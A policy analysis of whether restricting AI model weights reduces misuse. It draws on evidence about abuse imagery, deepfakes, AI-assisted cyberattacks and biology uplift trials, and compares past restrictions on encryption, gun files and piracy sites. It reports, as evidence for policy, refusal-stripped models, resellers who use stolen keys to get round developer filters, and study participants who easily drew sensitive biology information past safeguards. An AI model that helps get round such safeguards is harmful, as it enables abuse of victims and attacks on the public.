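Companies that fixed their own code were much faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic sold to the public. Open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws from Anthropic's scans by about the same date. A company can assign its own engineers and release the fix itself, while a volunteer may have to handle a stranger's report in their spare time. Extra staff might have helped many defenders more than early access to a better model.

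The open-source figures suggest that a delay prevents less harm than the first row of the table shows. If 12% of reported flaws have a fix after about seven months, the number of known weaknesses falls by roughly 2% a month. If the worked example uses 2% instead of 10% and assumes no substitutes, a five-month delay reduces harm by very roughly 25%. Many of the reports were recent, so the 12% figure makes maintainers look slower than they are. However, some users never install a fix, and harm may not fall in proportion to the number of flaws. The reduction could be much larger for a browser like Firefox, which updates itself and whose developer fixed all 271 flaws in one version.

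### How much the restriction contributed

Glasswing combined a restricted model with a lot of money and attention, so it is hard to tell which led to the discoveries. In June, Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that 21 major organisations had published 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But it noted that spending on the search had also risen sharply, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is only weak evidence that those models could have found the flaws themselves, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

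The early results for curl also support these doubts. Its developers had used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined the code, and the new model found just one low-severity flaw. Epoch AI thought the model's clearer advantages in this work were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

Epoch AI was much more confident about exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This favours a restriction if older models are nearly as good at finding flaws, because most defenders can then do useful work without the restricted model, while attackers lack its greatest advantage, which is in exploits. But much of the search for flaws could then also have been done with older models, without any restriction, if somebody had paid for it.

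We do not know how many attacks the restriction prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could also mean that maintainers fixed the worst flaws before attackers learned of them. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what attackers would have done with access to Mythos Preview in April, which nobody tested.

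Defenders also have to prepare for the next model. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had found new critical flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems. The findings included a way to take over a Linux machine without its user clicking on anything. Earlier repairs still help against attackers whose models are only as good as Mythos Preview, but each stronger model starts a new period of preparation, often before defenders have finished the last one.

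## Who misuses open-weight models, and would a restriction have stopped them?

Developers cannot monitor models that run on other people's computers, so outsiders learn of misuse only when it leaves traces, such as images posted online, conversations on criminal forums or attacks that victims report. The evidence is therefore fairly good for sexual imagery and weaker for hacking. For biological weapons, it consists almost entirely of experiments.

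Chatbots altered to remove their refusals have become much more common, but nobody knows how much the number of people misusing them has grown. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that in spring 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Its examples of harmful use are anecdotes. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a user of a cybercrime forum wanted help with scam calls. Such models can also be useful to police and security researchers.

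### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and gets it removed. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. In the first half of 2026 IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images, 40% more than the 4,512 found in all of 2025, as Pandey reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a slightly higher 2025 figure of 4,586, which would make the increase 38%.

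Analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or the data attached to the file indicates this, so the true numbers are probably higher. The counts also don't show which models offenders used. IWF's evidence about the models comes from what its analysts read on offenders' forums, where open models, which run offline without filters or monitoring, "remain the tool of choice". Members of some forums warn each other against services such as xAI's Grok because the company could trace users, and some forums ban people who try such services.

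For these offenders, a closed model is a poor substitute even when it is easier to use and makes better images. Inconvenience doesn't deter them much. One described many hours of practice and encouraged others to keep trying. Less patient offenders can use add-on files made by others, which adapt a general image generator to a particular purpose. On one forum in December 2025, analysts counted 202 of these files, many of them made to depict real children. One offender had earlier shared add-ons for 128 different victims.

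If no company had ever published the weights of a capable image generator, this group would probably have made much less AI imagery, since its members avoid closed generators. They would still have had other tools. For example, a man convicted in Britain in 2024 had used the AI function of an ordinary 3D graphics program to turn everyday photographs of children into abuse images, some of which he sold. Restricting the same generators today would do almost nothing to stop committed offenders, who already have copies on their own machines.

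Offenders would still benefit from better models. IWF reports that some newer models make convincing images of a specific child without any add-on, which reduces the skill required. It expects offenders to gain from each advance as open models catch up with closed ones. Withholding a future image or video generator could therefore limit how realistic this material becomes and how many people can make it.

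### Deepfakes of adults

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a public site for sharing image models. Almost all were variants of a general image generator, each adapted to produce lifelike pictures of one identifiable person. People downloaded the tagged models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 downloads each.

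Not all of these variants were meant for sexual images. About 15% were tagged "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", but Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid those tags. Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at about 2,000 deepfake variants and found that 96% depicted women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the person's consent. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers did not generate any images themselves, for ethical reasons, and nobody knows how many images the downloaders made.

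Uploaders were few compared with downloaders. Only 2,804 accounts had posted a celebrity variant, and half of those had posted just one, while one account had posted 975. Profit doesn't seem to have been the main motive, at least on the site itself, where tips for all these variants totaled roughly $1,500. Making a variant takes a small set of photographs and a good consumer computer, and using someone else's takes even less effort.

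The computing threshold in the 2025 US rule on weights was too high to cover the generators behind these variants. The model card for an early version of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators first released in 2022, reports 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. Even if every chip had run at its maximum speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, training would have used about 1.7 × 10^23 operations. The threshold was 10^26, nearly 600 times higher. The generators are also small and widely copied. The two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion were downloaded 5 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

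The study suggests that restricting newer models could still reduce this misuse, even though older ones are already available. In August 2024, Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open image generator, and uploads of celebrity variants jumped the same month. By December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. Among models with the model family's name in the title, deepfake variants of Flux were downloaded 722,000 times on Civitai within about five months, compared with 759,000 times for variants of Stable Diffusion, which people had been sharing for two years.

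If Black Forest Labs had kept Flux closed, some of these people would have carried on with Stable Diffusion, and others might not have bothered. The study can't separate the two groups, but it does show that Stable Diffusion didn't appeal equally to everyone. Restricting Flux could therefore well have reduced misuse without ending it.

### Teenagers and nudify apps

The least skilled misusers rely on deepfake apps, including "nudify" apps that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. About one in eight British 13- to 17-year-olds has seen people their own age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others, according to a survey that IWF quotes. In South Korea, deepfakes of pupils and students spread through more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions in 2024, and more than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers.

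Victims' reports also suggest growth. In the first half of 2026, children in Britain made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of the images may have been made with ordinary image editing.

Inconvenience probably deters teenagers more than any other group, but a restriction on publishing weights would affect them only indirectly. An app maker that already has a copy of an old generator can keep serving them for years. Closed services can be just as convenient. The IWF cites a study that found Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images, of adults and children, in 11 days. Grok's owner could have prevented that with better filters, whatever the law said about publishing weights. Rules for apps and services are therefore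 likely to reduce misuse by teenagers more than a restriction on weights would.

### Cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC attributes the rise to programs that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step with little human help. Security professionals originally built such programs to test their clients' defences.

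Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combine programs such as Artex with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Artex is currently the most popular of these programs and was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The agency found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten password key or an unprotected interface, and that the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Both observations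 can be true if attackers mostly used AI to find old mistakes faster and had little need for newly discovered flaws.

Withholding GLM-5.3 might not have prevented these attacks. Z.AI published its weights on 4 September, just as the rise began, but Martin names six attack programs and no models, so the timing is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 contributed. Finding a forgotten key doesn't require the best model, so if Z.AI had kept GLM-5.3 private, attackers could have used GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were already public. They would also still have had the attack programs, which a rule about weights doesn't cover.

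A restriction that had kept all capable open models private since 2025 might have done more. Criminals who work for profit care about costs, and cheap models let them try many more targets for the same money. Suppose one attempt in 500 succeeds and earns the attacker $5,000. Each attempt then brings in $10 on average, so a restriction that raised the cost of an attempt from $1 to $40 would stop these attacks, even if everybody could still get a suitable model. It would not stop attacks on carefully chosen victims who might pay millions.

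State-sponsored groups have more alternatives than anyone else. They can hire skilled staff, build their own models or steal someone else's. Some of them use the same program as ordinary criminals, which suggests that they choose it because it is cheap and convenient. They would lose some time without it.

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, expects open weights to let people with basic technical knowledge attempt attacks that were beyond them, criminal gangs work on a larger scale at lower cost, and states work faster. These predictions are based on what the models could do rather than on a count of attacks, but the NCSC's account fits the prediction about scale and cost fairly well. It gives less support to the prediction about beginners, because the agency compared the tools with what a typical attacker could already do.

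De Gregorio also notes that sellers on criminal forums were offering models built specifically for hacking by early 2025, so criminals had suppliers willing to adapt models for them well before the present wave. Those suppliers may depend on new open-weight releases to improve their products. If so, a restriction would slow them down, but it would not remove the models they already sell.

### What resold access means for access rules

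The other route the NCSC mentions is resold access, which doesn't involve published weights. A reseller gets access to a closed model, for example with a stolen key or an account opened under a false name, and sells it to people the developer would have turned away. Resale weakens the case for restricting open models, because some attackers could switch to a closed one. It also shows how restrictions that rely on controlling access can be evaded.

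An identity check at sign-up lets the developer verify who opened an account, but not who is using it. If a reseller passes the check and serves 50 customers, the developer sees one verified customer with unusually high usage. A rule based on nationality, like the US order of June 2026, fails in the same way if the reseller has an American identity.

Even so, resold access is worse for an attacker than a downloaded model, because the developer's filters and monitoring still apply. When the developer closes the account, all 50 customers lose access, at least until the reseller finds another account. The developer may also be able to warn victims or give its records to the police. If a restriction on weights drove attackers to resellers, it might not reduce attempted attacks by much, but defenders would have a better chance of stopping them.

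Access rules therefore need to cover how people use a model as well as who signs up. A developer could limit how much each account may do, look for accounts that behave like many different people, and cancel stolen keys quickly. Customers would also have to keep their keys secure. Key security matters most for a model offered only to trusted partners, because the developer may let them do things it blocks for the public, and a thief with a partner's key could then do them too.

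In its account, the NCSC doesn't say how many attackers use open models and how many use resold access. Without that proportion, no one can say what share would switch if the open models disappeared. Even a rough estimate from the agency would be useful, because the value of restricting weights depends heavily on the proportion.

### Biological weapons

Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack carried out with the help of an open-weight model. Researchers instead measure "uplift", meaning how much better untrained people do at relevant tasks with an AI model than with only the internet. The results depend greatly on whether the tasks are done on paper or in a laboratory.

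AI models have greatly improved people's performance on written biology tasks. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of its closed model Claude Opus 4, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts scored the plans of those who used the model about 2.5 times as high as the plans of those who used only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they outperformed experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

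In the laboratory, the effect was much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted practical tasks in the summer of 2025, randomly assigned to use either AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The study's best estimate is that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data are also consistent with anything from a slight reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

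So mid-2025 models could explain a procedure to a novice much better than they could help the novice carry it out. This is reassuring about beginners, although the models tested are now well over a year old. It is less reassuring about people who already have laboratory skills, because they may need only the knowledge that models are good at supplying. A trial with novices can't show how much skilled people would gain.

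Developers began restricting closed models well before anyone had shown that they could produce a working weapon. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training build one. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

It is harder to say whether an open-weight model has reached the same level, but as of August 2025 probably none had. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, its staff trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology, as a malicious user might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that even this copy did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its threshold for strict safeguards. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in that result.

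By the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are probably as capable in biology as Claude Opus 4, but this is an inference from their general ability. On a general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro has overtaken closed models released a year after Claude Opus 4. It may be weaker in biology than in other subjects, especially if Moonshot removed dangerous material from the training data, and a general index would not show that. But Anthropic's standard was whether it could rule out the danger, and a developer that applied this standard to the best open-weight models would need good evidence to say that they fall short.

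Closed models are a partial substitute in this case too. Nearly 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. Safeguards have become stricter since then, and someone planning an attack would also have to worry about being noticed. With an open-weight model, they could ask as many questions as they like without that worry. For a plot that takes months, this privacy may matter more than slightly better answers.

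### Who would be affected by which restriction

The table compares how a restriction would likely affect four types of misuser. An old model, such as Stable Diffusion, has already been copied widely. A current model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, has public weights, but few people can run it on their own hardware. A restriction would therefore mainly mean making hosts and download sites stop offering it. A future model is clearly more capable than any published model, and a restriction would keep its weights private.

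"Evidence" means the entry is based on observed behaviour, such as which tools offenders use and what alternatives they have. "Inference" means it is based on reasoning about costs, skills and substitutes. No entry comes from a direct test of a restriction. The "skilled lone actor" covers both the offender who makes image add-ons for others and the trained biologist with a grudge. For the biologist, the entry on future models assumes that a model could supply the knowledge they still lack.

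| Misuser | Old model | Current model | Future model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | Little effect, because apps and copies are everywhere (evidence) | Some reduction, because most casual users depend on a host (inference) | Large reduction until a similar model appears in an easy app or a poorly guarded service (inference) |
| Criminal for profit | Little effect, because newer open models and resold access are on offer (evidence) | Higher costs and fewer low-value attacks, with some switching to resold access (inference) | Delay of some months, longer if no other developer publishes an equivalent (inference) |
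| Skilled lone actor | Almost no effect, because offenders keep copies offline (evidence) | Little effect, because one copy and some rented chips are enough (inference) | Possibly a large effect, because this person can neither build nor easily steal such a model (inference) |
| State | No effect (inference) | Minor inconvenience (inference) | Little effect on states that can build or steal an equivalent, more on the rest (inference) |

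## What happened when earlier technologies and models were restricted?

Nobody has directly tested how restricting open-weight models affects misuse, but governments and companies have restricted other things that people can copy. US export controls slowed the adoption of strong encryption for everyday use, although anyone who looked for it could get it. Blocking dozens of piracy websites at once moved some people to legal services, but blocking a single piracy site, or deleting image models from one hosting site, mostly sent people elsewhere.

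### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each extra binary digit (bit) doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. From 1992, US companies could easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. They usually needed a licence to export stronger products.

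A 40-bit key gave little protection. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who found one in eight days with a single $83,000 computer. Trying every 128-bit key, the length Netscape used in its browser for US customers, would have taken the same machine about 10^25 years. Many companies therefore sold a weaker version abroad, and some stayed out of foreign markets altogether, according to Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*

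Strong encryption was already available to people who looked for it. The American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. By March 1996 the company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. Sun Microsystems, a US computer maker, announced that it would sell a 128-bit encryption product from a Moscow firm, according to Computerwoche's *Porn out, encryption in*.

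Few foreign encryption products were convenient. Most people use encryption only if it comes built into a browser or an office program, and a US government study found no general-purpose foreign software that included it. Some of the specialised foreign products were also badly designed, including a British program that accepted a one-character key. The National Research Council thought that hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download strong encryption, but that these downloads were less of a threat to intelligence gathering than built-in encryption, because people used them less often.

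The council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. It added that low use abroad was partly due to lack of interest, since Americans rarely used encryption either, though they were free to. Major powers wrote their own encryption, which US controls could not affect. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the dispute, calls the controls of the early 1990s "increasingly ineffective" at stopping encryption from spreading. Both judgements can be right, because encryption can spread to many countries without many people using it.

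Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in shops and offered one with weak encryption as a download, because foreigners could download that version too. Americans could legally have either, but far more of them used the download because it was more convenient.

The US government loosened its encryption export rules in steps from 1996 and lifted almost all limits on retail products in January 2000. That month, more than 40% of secure websites outside the United States offered only weak encryption, according to Netcraft's *Most sites ready for SSL progress*. The newsletter Apache Week complained in 2000 that sites had no excuse for weak encryption, because full-strength server software was available worldwide, some of it free.

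Weak encryption remained in use after the export rules changed. Murray's *Changes In Deployment Of Cryptography, And Possible Causes* (2001) describes a survey of more than 8,000 secure servers in 2000, in which about 25% used only export-grade encryption. In Murray's next survey, a year after the rules changed, 23% of servers still had weak encryption, according to the lecture slides *So, what is used?* Much later, Netcraft found that only about 0.2% of sites were limited to weak encryption.

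Another Netcraft survey, *Crypto regulations cast long shadow*, counted how many of the keys that servers use to prove their identity were short enough to be vulnerable. It dates from some years after the rules changed and allows a rough comparison between countries.

| Country | Secure sites with short keys |
|---|---|
| Canada | 13.5% |
| United States | 15.1% |
| Britain | 26.5% |
| Spain | 31.9% |
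| France | 41.1% |

If short keys would have been as common in other countries as in the US had there been no export controls, the controls raised the share of short keys by about 11 percentage points in Britain and 17 in Spain. France also had its own laws against strong encryption. Other differences between countries, such as how often companies replaced their software, may explain part of the gap.

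Encryption controls had two advantages that a US restriction on AI weights would lack. In the 1990s, US companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and foreign companies had not filled the gap that the controls left. Today most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The controls also worked mainly on businesses that didn't care much how strong their encryption was. Someone who writes a scam email with the most convenient chatbot may care just as little about which model they use, but an offender who practises for hours with image generators does care.

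### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that people can make almost entirely on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the company to take the files down, because posting them might amount to exporting arms without a licence. People had already downloaded about 100,000 copies, and some shared them on file-sharing sites. In a 2018 settlement the department agreed to allow publication, but several states sued to stop it. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has controlled the posting of such files.

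Throughout the dispute, anyone who searched could find files for printing guns. Printed guns have since become more common at crime scenes. Police in 20 US cities recovered 32 of them in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to figures from Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, reported by the Florida public broadcaster WUFT (2025). The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025) notes that printed guns are still rare compared with the tens of thousands of firearms that US police seize each year.

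The restrictions didn't stop people from making the guns, but they may have slowed their spread. The recovery figures start seven years after the State Department's order, so they don't measure its early effects. Over the same period, printers became cheaper, designers produced better guns, and police learned to recognise them. A count of recovered guns alone cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of the legal dispute.

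A restriction on a related product seems to have worked better. Polymer80 sold kits that buyers could finish at home into guns without serial numbers. Everytown reports that police recoveries of guns made from these kits fell 43% between 2022 and 2024, after lawsuits and new regulations. Polymer80 had to manufacture and ship every kit, so authorities could cut off the supply by acting against one company. By contrast, people can copy a file from each other without involving its original publisher. Some former kit buyers may have turned to printing, which would make the effect on homemade guns as a whole smaller than 43%.

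Files for printed guns, like model weights, are free to copy but useless without a machine. A printed gun also needs assembly, testing and ammunition, and it can be in only one place at a time. A person who gets an AI model working can offer it to thousands of others online, so the practical obstacles that still keep printed guns fairly rare would protect less well against the misuse of a model.

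### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. At first it published only a version less than a tenth of that size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

No comparable model was public in February, but other developers had most of what they needed to build one because OpenAI had published a paper on its method. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The restriction therefore delayed public access to a model of this kind by six months, although OpenAI took nine months to release its own.

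In November 2019 OpenAI said that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused so far. The delay in releasing the full model may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The case is a close precedent for the staged releases of 2026, because OpenAI also withheld model weights and did so for a similar length of time. But GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and OpenAI's partners, who had no comparable list of software flaws to fix, used the delay mainly to study and detect machine-written text.

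Meta tried a different restriction in February 2023. It offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied and promised not to pass them on. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but within days programmers were running the smallest version on ordinary laptops. In July Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

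Other open language models already existed when LLaMA's weights leaked, but LLaMA did more with less hardware, so many developers switched to it and adapted it. We can't infer from its popularity how many people misused it. The leak does show that when a developer gives the files to many people and relies on their promises not to share them, a single broken promise can defeat the restriction. The partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview without receiving its weights, so a dishonest partner could have misused the access but could not have posted the model online.

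### Deleting Stable Diffusion 1.5

In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 without publicly explaining why. Eight months earlier, researchers had reported that the image collection the model's training data was drawn from included child sexual abuse material.

By then the model had been public for almost two years, and many people and companies had their own copies. Another account uploaded a copy to Hugging Face, so users could keep using the model after changing one line in their software. People were still making add-ons for it a year later. *Customization under Fire* (2026) reports 261 new ones in one month in mid-2025 on LibLib, one of several sites that host them.

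These uploads show that the model remained in use, but not whether use had fallen. If it had, newer generators might have been the reason. The case is also a weak test of restriction because Runway deleted only its own page and did not try to get other copies removed.

### Banning models of real people

Civitai, which had hosted the celebrity add-ons that Hawkins and colleagues studied, banned all models of real people in May 2025. It cited new laws and pressure from its payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

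Civitai deleted at least 50,000 AI models of real people, but it gave uploaders notice, and volunteers among its users organised to save them. Two months later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. The uploaders had given them names such as "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity. The volunteers instead used a separate website, where users can enter a deleted model's old name or address to get a link to the copy. They also shared a program for moving models in batches.

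Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent. After the news site Transformer sent it a list of models for making such content, Hugging Face removed some but left others, including one of an actress that referred to a film she had made at 15. It also did not ban the most active uploaders, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports.

The 5,000 copies are about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. That is a minimum, because users also moved models to other sites. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models adapted for harmful uses, found a sudden migration of these models to the archive site CivArchive soon after Civitai tightened its safety rules in April 2025. Harmful models listed on CivArchive averaged about 23,000 downloads each, versus about 1,500 on Civitai. The archive is therefore not obscure, but the averages don't show how many of those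 downloads came after the move, and the archive may hold more of the popular models.

On 4chan, users share links to models that make sexual images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that nearly all of these links led to one archive, and that 63% of the models there had at some point been deleted from the site that first hosted them. The study sensibly concludes that platforms should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication. The finding shows that many deleted models survive, but we can't tell from it what share do, because people share links that work and a model that vanished completely after its deletion would not appear in the sample.

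Sharing of models and related tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, about two months after the ban. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) suggests that some activity may have moved there from Civitai. Three quarters of the requests for resources came from people who wanted tools to make images themselves.

None of these figures shows whether fewer people now use models of real people. People who once searched Civitai for a name must now know about an archive. Some have probably given up, but those who kept looking have a well-organised group helping them.

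The add-ons are closely comparable to other AI weights because they are weights themselves. But they are often well under a gigabyte, so one volunteer can move hundreds in an evening. A large language model takes up more than a thousand times as much space, so fewer people could store or host copies.

### Did deepfake activity fall?

The best before-and-after study from this period covers the sharing of deepfakes rather than the models used to make them. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for them, shut down because a service provider had dropped it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined what happened on three other sites.

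For each site, they estimated how many deepfake posts there would have been without these events, using a weighted average of posts in the site's other pornographic sections. That average had closely followed the number of deepfake posts until April. They treated any later gap between the average and the actual number of deepfake posts as the effect of the events.

Activity rose on all three sites. One large forum had about 737 more deepfake posts a week than expected and 111 more new contributors. On a second site, AI-generated posts rose by about 103 a week. A 4chan board where people ask for sexual images had about 3,300 more posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86% asked for deepfakes. Many of the victims were wives, classmates or colleagues of the person asking.

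Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved activity without reducing it. But users leaving MrDeepfakes probably cannot account for the whole increase, because that site had gathered 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and the first forum alone gained more than five times that weekly number. Better and cheaper generators may have raised activity everywhere. The increase on that forum also began in March, before either event, perhaps because users expected stricter enforcement. The 4chan result is the least certain, since the site was offline for much of April and the researchers had few other boards to compare it with.

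Civitai's ban came in the same weeks, so the study cannot isolate its effect. But a ban that made deepfakes much harder to produce would probably have led to some decline by September, when the data end, and there was none.

### Blocking piracy websites

Film piracy provides much better measurements of the effects of inconvenience. In 2012, British courts ordered the six largest internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. The courts ordered blocks on 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The blocks removed no films from the internet, and users could still go to another site or use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

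*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used records from a company that pays volunteers to let it track their browsing. The data for the 2014 block covered 24,620 people over seven months. Everyone faced the same block, but it mattered more to people who had often visited the blocked sites, so if they changed their habits more than people who had rarely or never used the sites, the block was probably the reason. For the two earlier blocks, the company supplied only averages for ten groups of users, so those results are less precise.

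| Block | Visits to other piracy sites | Use of paid legal streaming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 site, 2012 | Rose | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Fell for sites that store films, but not for file-sharing (torrent) sites | Rose 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Fell | Rose 7–12% |

Visits to the 53 blocked sites dropped by 88%, and visits to other piracy sites did not make up the difference. People who had visited the blocked sites 10 to 50 times a month went from about 67 monthly visits across all piracy sites to about 29. Part of that drop would have happened without the block, because piracy was already declining and people selected for visiting often in one period tend to visit less in the next. Danaher and colleagues therefore don't estimate how much piracy the block prevented.

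The rise in legal viewing was small in absolute terms, at one extra visit to a streaming service every four to six months per affected person.

The study also followed people for only three months after each block, so the effect may have faded as they found new sites.

Danaher and colleagues think that the larger blocks worked by making it harder to find and learn to use other piracy sites. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but after losing twenty they must find an unfamiliar one and risk malicious software. The 2013 results support this explanation. Many of the blocked sites listed links to films stored elsewhere, and visits fell at the storage sites that depended on such lists. Fear of getting caught should also have reduced visits to torrent sites, but those visits did not fall.

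Studies from other countries mostly fit the pattern. When Dutch internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, there was no lasting fall in piracy. When German authorities shut down Kino.to, a popular site that linked to pirated videos, new sites replaced it. The closure of Megaupload, which stored the films itself, raised digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5% to 8.5%. Later blocks raised legal viewing by 8.1% and 3.1% in India and by 5.2% in Brazil, but also sent more people to piracy sites that remained open, according to Complete Music Update's *New study says web-blocking drives people from piracy to legit sites* (2024).

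The film industry has an interest in these results, and its US trade association gives money to the research centre behind the British study. Danaher told TorrentFreak that the centre guarantees the right to publish any result. That claim is easier to believe given the finding that the first block failed, which the industry is unlikely to have wanted.

Restricting published weights is like blocking access to pirated films, because the files stay online and people can look for another route to them. But film pirates who give up can watch much the same thing on Netflix for a few pounds a month, while there is no lawful substitute for a deepfake of a classmate or a ransomware attack. Would-be misusers may therefore search for longer than film pirates did, and those who do give up will more often abandon the activity altogether.

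### When did a restriction reduce use?

The evidence is strongest for encryption and for the larger website blocks, and weak for most of the AI cases.

| Restriction | Effect on use | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Slower everyday use abroad | Fair, from surveys that compare countries |
| Printed-gun files | Unclear, with use rising later | Weak, with no figures from the early years |
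| GPT-2 | Public access delayed by six months, effect on misuse unclear | Weak |
| LLaMA | Restriction failed within about a week | Good on the leak, weak on misuse |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Unclear, with copies still in use | Weak |
| Models of real people | Many models moved, effect on use unclear | Fair on the move, weak on use |
| One piracy site | Users moved to other sites | Fair |
| 19 or 53 piracy sites | Less use of some or all other piracy sites, more legal viewing | Good, but for three months only |

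How many sources a restriction closes seems to matter a great deal. Civitai's ban, like the block on The Pirate Bay, closed the best-known source but left others open. If Hugging Face and the archives had deleted the same models that month, more users might have given up, as film pirates did when they lost many sites at once. A US rule on publishing weights would also leave some sources open.

When a restriction makes copies harder to find, volunteers can undo much of the inconvenience. Some built a search page for deleted Civitai models that could make deepfakes, much as sites like Kino.to listed links to pirated films. A regulator who wants to deter casual users may therefore achieve more by getting such a page taken down than by pursuing every copy. This works only if the page is hard to replace, and Kino.to was easy to replace.

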